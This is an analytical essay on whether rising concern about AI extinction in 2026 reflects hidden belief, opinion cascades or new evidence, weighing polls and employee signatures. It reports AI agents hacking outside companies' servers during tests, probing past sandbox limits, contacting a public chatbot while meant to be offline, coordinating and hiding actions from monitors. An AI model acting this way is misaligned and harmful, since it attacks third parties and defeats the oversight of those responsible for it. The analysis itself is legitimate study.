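Meta and Google had similar incidents. Meta said in August that one of its models had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May, reportedly without taking any information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

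Some of the tests had a common source, so the four companies do not provide four independent pieces of evidence. The security firm Irregular ran the Google test and also tested OpenAI models. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm had made up a company name for one exercise without noticing that a real website used it. Models from several of its customers took part in that exercise, and in a small fraction of runs they considered attacking the real site. All four of Anthropic's incidents also came from a single partner's tests. The Hugging Face attack is better independent evidence, because it began in OpenAI's own systems.

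### Pauses and growing capabilities

OpenAI's first pause began in late July, lasted two weeks, and covered one kind of training for models it planned to release. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that tightening security caused great cost and delay. Monitoring alone increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by roughly 20%.

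The new safeguards soon failed. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to be offline found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, and OpenAI stopped training again. The company resumed training on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

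The first pause began about six weeks before Jacob Coxon's post, so the alarm after the post cannot have caused that pause. A company that gives up weeks of training probably thinks the problem is serious. But the problem was hacking, and OpenAI also had legal and commercial reasons to stop its models from attacking other companies.

AI models were becoming much better at hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April but gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In August OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own rules. Models had also become more persistent. OpenAI wrote in July that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a new one often kept looking for a way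 round them.

But more capable models do not always behave worse. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These were simulations, so the newer models might behave differently on the real internet.

### How far this is from extinction

For AI to wipe out humanity, models would probably have to act against people's wishes, keep doing so when people tried to stop them, and gain the means to kill everyone.

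The incidents are strong evidence that models can take harmful actions nobody asked for. There is also some evidence that models can be hard to stop. OpenAI's agents left their first note on 12 May, but its security staff did not uncover the attack until 19 and 20 July. The outside groups METR and Redwood Research later found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. But OpenAI moved to shut the agents down as soon as it understood what they were doing. None of the incidents involved anything close to the means to kill everyone.

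The conditions were also unusual, because the developers had asked the models to hack something and had weakened the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. An agent that the British government's AI Security Institute was testing proposed a malicious change to a real software project, and the institute later pointed out that the public doesn't get models in this state (UK AISI). Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that Claude had hidden its actions, worked with other agents or pursued any goal beyond the task. But OpenAI's agents did work together, and some adopted goals from each other.

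How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on what that person expected. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and thinks break-outs like these were 90% likely by 2026 if a catastrophe is coming and 60% likely if it isn't. The incidents should then raise her estimate only to about 14%. Someone who had assumed that AI models never do anything their users haven't asked for has more reason to change their mind.

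### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the three explanations with what is known. "No data" means nobody seems to have published the measurement that would test the prediction.

| | Hidden belief | Cascade | New evidence | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential answers before September 2026 | Already alarmed | Mostly calm | Calm until the incidents | 45% of the public concerned in April; company staff: no data beyond a few interviews |
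| Timing | Jump when speaking becomes safer | Jump when others voice alarm | Rise after each disclosure | Some reaction in August, far more after Coxon's post |
| Well-informed people | Say more but think the same | Change less than others | Change their minds if surprised | A few individual statements; otherwise no data |
| Parties | Bigger rise where more people hid their views | Can differ by group | Similar rise in each | Since 2023, liberals up 19 points and conservatives down 1 |
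| Response to corrections | Little change | Fades if people were copying, lasts if they fear disapproval | Follows the corrected evidence | No data |
| Persistence | Lasts | May fade or last | Lasts while the evidence stands | Fell after 2023 and recovered by April 2026; since September: no data |

The cascade explanation is the hardest of the three to refute because it allows opposite results in two of the rows. Anyone who proposes a cascade should say beforehand whether people are copying each other or protecting their reputations. Otherwise, neither a quick recovery nor the lack of one would count against the claim.

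The timing partly fits the third explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their incidents between 21 July and 5 August. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that by 10 August there was a wave of concern about the models and members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Politicians were therefore reacting to the incidents a month before Coxon resigned. But the incidents alone don't explain why attention rose so sharply in the two days after his post, which contained little new information.

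Later events are harder to separate. Anthropic published its more worrying assessment on 9 September, the day after the post. Google's incident became public nine days later, and OpenAI announced its second pause on 25 September. Someone who told a pollster in late September that they had become more worried could have been reacting to any of these events, to Coxon, or to something a neighbour said.

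None of these events can explain why concern had already risen in the polls. YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race was rising between March and June 2025. It was nearly back to its 2023 level by 2 April 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos and before OpenAI's agents left their first note. Other news about AI may have contributed, but so may ordinary conversation.

The polls show how worried well-informed people were, but not whether they changed their minds. YouGov found in early 2026 that 43% of Americans who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 about sixteen possible problems with AI for *What concerns people about AI?*. People who said they knew more about AI were neither more nor less worried on average, though only ten called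 themselves experts. Both surveys came before the incidents.

Anthropic's revised explanation of its incidents could have been a good test of how people respond to corrections. In July the company mainly blamed a faulty set-up, and in September it also blamed the models' behaviour. People who were following the evidence should have become more worried after the second account, while those following the crowd might not have noticed it. A pollster would have had to question the same people before and after, and the heavy attention to Coxon's post would still have made the result harder to interpret.

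### Three inferences from the polls

In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 people YouGov asked were concerned that AI would end the human race. A cascade in September 2026 cannot have created a worry that so many people had already expressed, though it could have strengthened the worry or made people talk about it more. An earlier cascade might have raised the 2023 figure, because YouGov asked the question less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a pause. However, if the letter had caused only a brief scare, the figure should have fallen sharply by November, but it was still 43%.

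From 2023 to 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives (YouGov), which suggests that political groups influenced what people concluded. If everyone had seen the same evidence and responded to it in the same way, concern should have risen in both groups. More likely, liberals heard more alarm from people they trusted, or conservatives heard more reassurance.

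The partisan gap may be fairly recent. In October 2025, Travis M. found no link between people's politics and their average worry about AI. In early 2026, Democrats were nine points more likely than Republicans to be concerned about a technology ending the human race. The surveys asked different questions, so they give only a rough idea of when the gap opened.

Liberals may still have responded to the evidence. Suppose the incidents and other news raised concern by 10 points in both groups, while political messages raised it by another 9 among liberals and lowered it by 11 among conservatives. The result would be the same 19-point rise among liberals and 1-point fall among conservatives. The two groups may also have read different news, so that fewer conservatives heard about the incidents.

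The third inference concerns how little priority people gave to AI. In the poll that Jain described, taken three months before Coxon's post, almost all of the voters who expected AI to cause human extinction left it out of their two most important issues. Most of them had probably never considered what their answer about extinction implied. They were probably not hiding their beliefs out of embarrassment, because they told the pollster in the same survey that they expected extinction.

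Some may have had a better reason, such as expecting the danger to be decades away or doubting that politicians could do anything about it. They could easily have filled both places on the list with high prices and health care.

People may quickly change an opinion they have not thought through when something makes them think about it. There is a hint of this in the same poll, where voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compared the situation to the end of *Roe v. Wade*. Before the Supreme Court overturned that decision, polls showed that overturning it was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans.

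Most such people had probably not thought enough about the danger to have a hidden belief about it, though in September they could easily have seemed to be revealing one.

### How much 1,100 signatures are worth

Many of the 1,100 AI company employees who signed the July letter work together and read the same things, so they may share the same mistakes. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had all reached their views separately.

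Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose that n people each estimate the size of a danger, and that each estimate differs from the truth by some error. The errors have the same variance σ², a measure of how large they tend to be, and the average correlation between two people's errors is ρ. If ρ is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if ρ is 1 everyone makes exactly the same error. The error in the group's average then has variance

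σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For m people with unrelated errors, the variance would be σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

so n related opinions are worth m independent ones.

| Number of opinions | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,100 | 92 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If ρ is 0.1, the 1,100 signatures count as about ten independent opinions, and the last thousand add less than one. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about two. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many people sign.

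Nobody has measured ρ for employees of AI companies, so these figures are only examples. The formula assumes that everyone is equally well informed and that each person's opinion counts equally. It also treats opinions as numerical estimates, but people who signed the letter only agreed that AI should be slowed down and gave no estimate of the risk of extinction. It leaves out people who read the letter and decided not to sign.

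The number of independent opinions depends on where they come from. Suppose the 1,100 signers worked at ten companies, 110 at each, with ρ = 0.5 between colleagues and no correlation between people at different companies. Each company would contribute about two independent opinions, for a total of about 20 instead of 2. For the same reason, a worried scientist who has never worked with the signers may add more evidence than another hundred of the signers' colleagues.

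The signers may be right even if the number is low. The formula discounts errors that people share, but people may also agree because they have all seen the same sound evidence. Ten independent opinions from people who test AI models every day could be better evidence than a thousand from people who have only read about them. If all 1,100 had seen the same alarming test result, a reader would learn more from the result than from the signatures.

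### What the polls can and cannot measure

Our World in Data notes that most surveys on AI are snapshots and few give comparable results over a long period. Even YouGov's repeated question is hard to interpret, because people who expect extinction and people who dread the idea without expecting it can both say they are "concerned".

The research group Rethink Priorities tried to separate people's expectations about AI from their everyday worry in a survey of 2,444 Americans in April 2023. It found that 72% worried only a little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. It also estimated that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Earlier that month, YouGov had found that 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause extinction, but its question set no time limit. When Rethink Priorities asked for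 the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

Some people also tend to agree with survey questions, or to pick the same part of the scale every time. In Travis M.'s survey, people who were more worried about one problem with AI were usually more worried about the others. The average correlation between two worries was 0.48, even though the list ranged from students cheating to armed drones. This could mean that people have a general attitude to AI, that some people say they are worried about almost anything a survey mentions, or both. Respondents were paying some attention to the questions, because they were much less worried that AI itself could suffer.

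People who answer anonymously online have little reason to please anyone, so a rise in these polls is unlikely to be mostly pretence. But the polls can't show how much people hold back in front of colleagues or neighbours unless researchers also know what the same people say in public.

Rethink Priorities tested indirectly for hidden belief by asking people what share of Americans they thought would call extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both above the 9% who gave that answer themselves. Some respondents may have been hiding their own view, since people who are embarrassed by a belief may reveal it by attributing it to others. Respondents may also have guessed too high.

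In another way, this result counts against hidden belief among the general public. The Saudi men in Bursztyn and colleagues' study kept quiet about their support for women working outside the home partly because they underestimated how many other men agreed. Americans in 2023 seem to have overestimated how many others expected AI to cause extinction soon, so they had less reason to think they were alone. This reasoning doesn't apply to employees of AI companies, who risk their jobs as well as their reputations.

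Poll results also depend on how pollsters find people. YouGov questions volunteers from an online panel, who may use technology more than other people do. Some surveys, such as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), which covers 1,330 adults questioned in February and March, choose people at random instead. Random selection makes an unusual sample less likely, but people can still misunderstand "concerned" or give agreeable answers.

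### Studies that would settle more of it

The most useful study of the public would interview the same people repeatedly, because separate polls can miss a great deal of change. If 45% of people are concerned in each of two years, they could be the same people, or one fifth of the population could have calmed down while another fifth became worried. Researchers could also ask participants which incidents they had heard of, whom they had talked to about AI and whether they had spoken about it in public. People who became worried after reading about the break-ins would fit the third explanation, and people who became worried only after their friends did would fit a cascade.

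Researchers need to compare what AI company employees say confidentially with what they say publicly. An outside group could ask employees how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they trust their employer's safety plans. Before they answered, it would tell a random half that it would publish their answers with their names, and promise the other half secrecy. If employees expressed more alarm in confidence, that would mean they were hiding worry in public, while more alarm in the public answers would mean some were feigning it. With about 400 people in each half, the study would have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference. The main difficulty would be persuading frightened employees to take part, because those who refused might have the most to hide.

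An experiment could separate the effect of evidence from the effect of other people's alarm. Researchers would give one group Anthropic's account of what Mythos 5 did, tell a second group only how many people had shared Coxon's post, give a third group both, and a fourth neither. Later they would correct something each group had read and see whose worry fell. They could run the same test with the November outages.

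No one can now collect confidential answers from before September 2026, but some may already exist. AI companies may have kept old staff surveys, which an outside researcher could compare with what the same employees later said in public. YouGov may still be able to reach some of the 20,810 people it questioned in April 2023, whose original answers record what they thought before most of the argument began.
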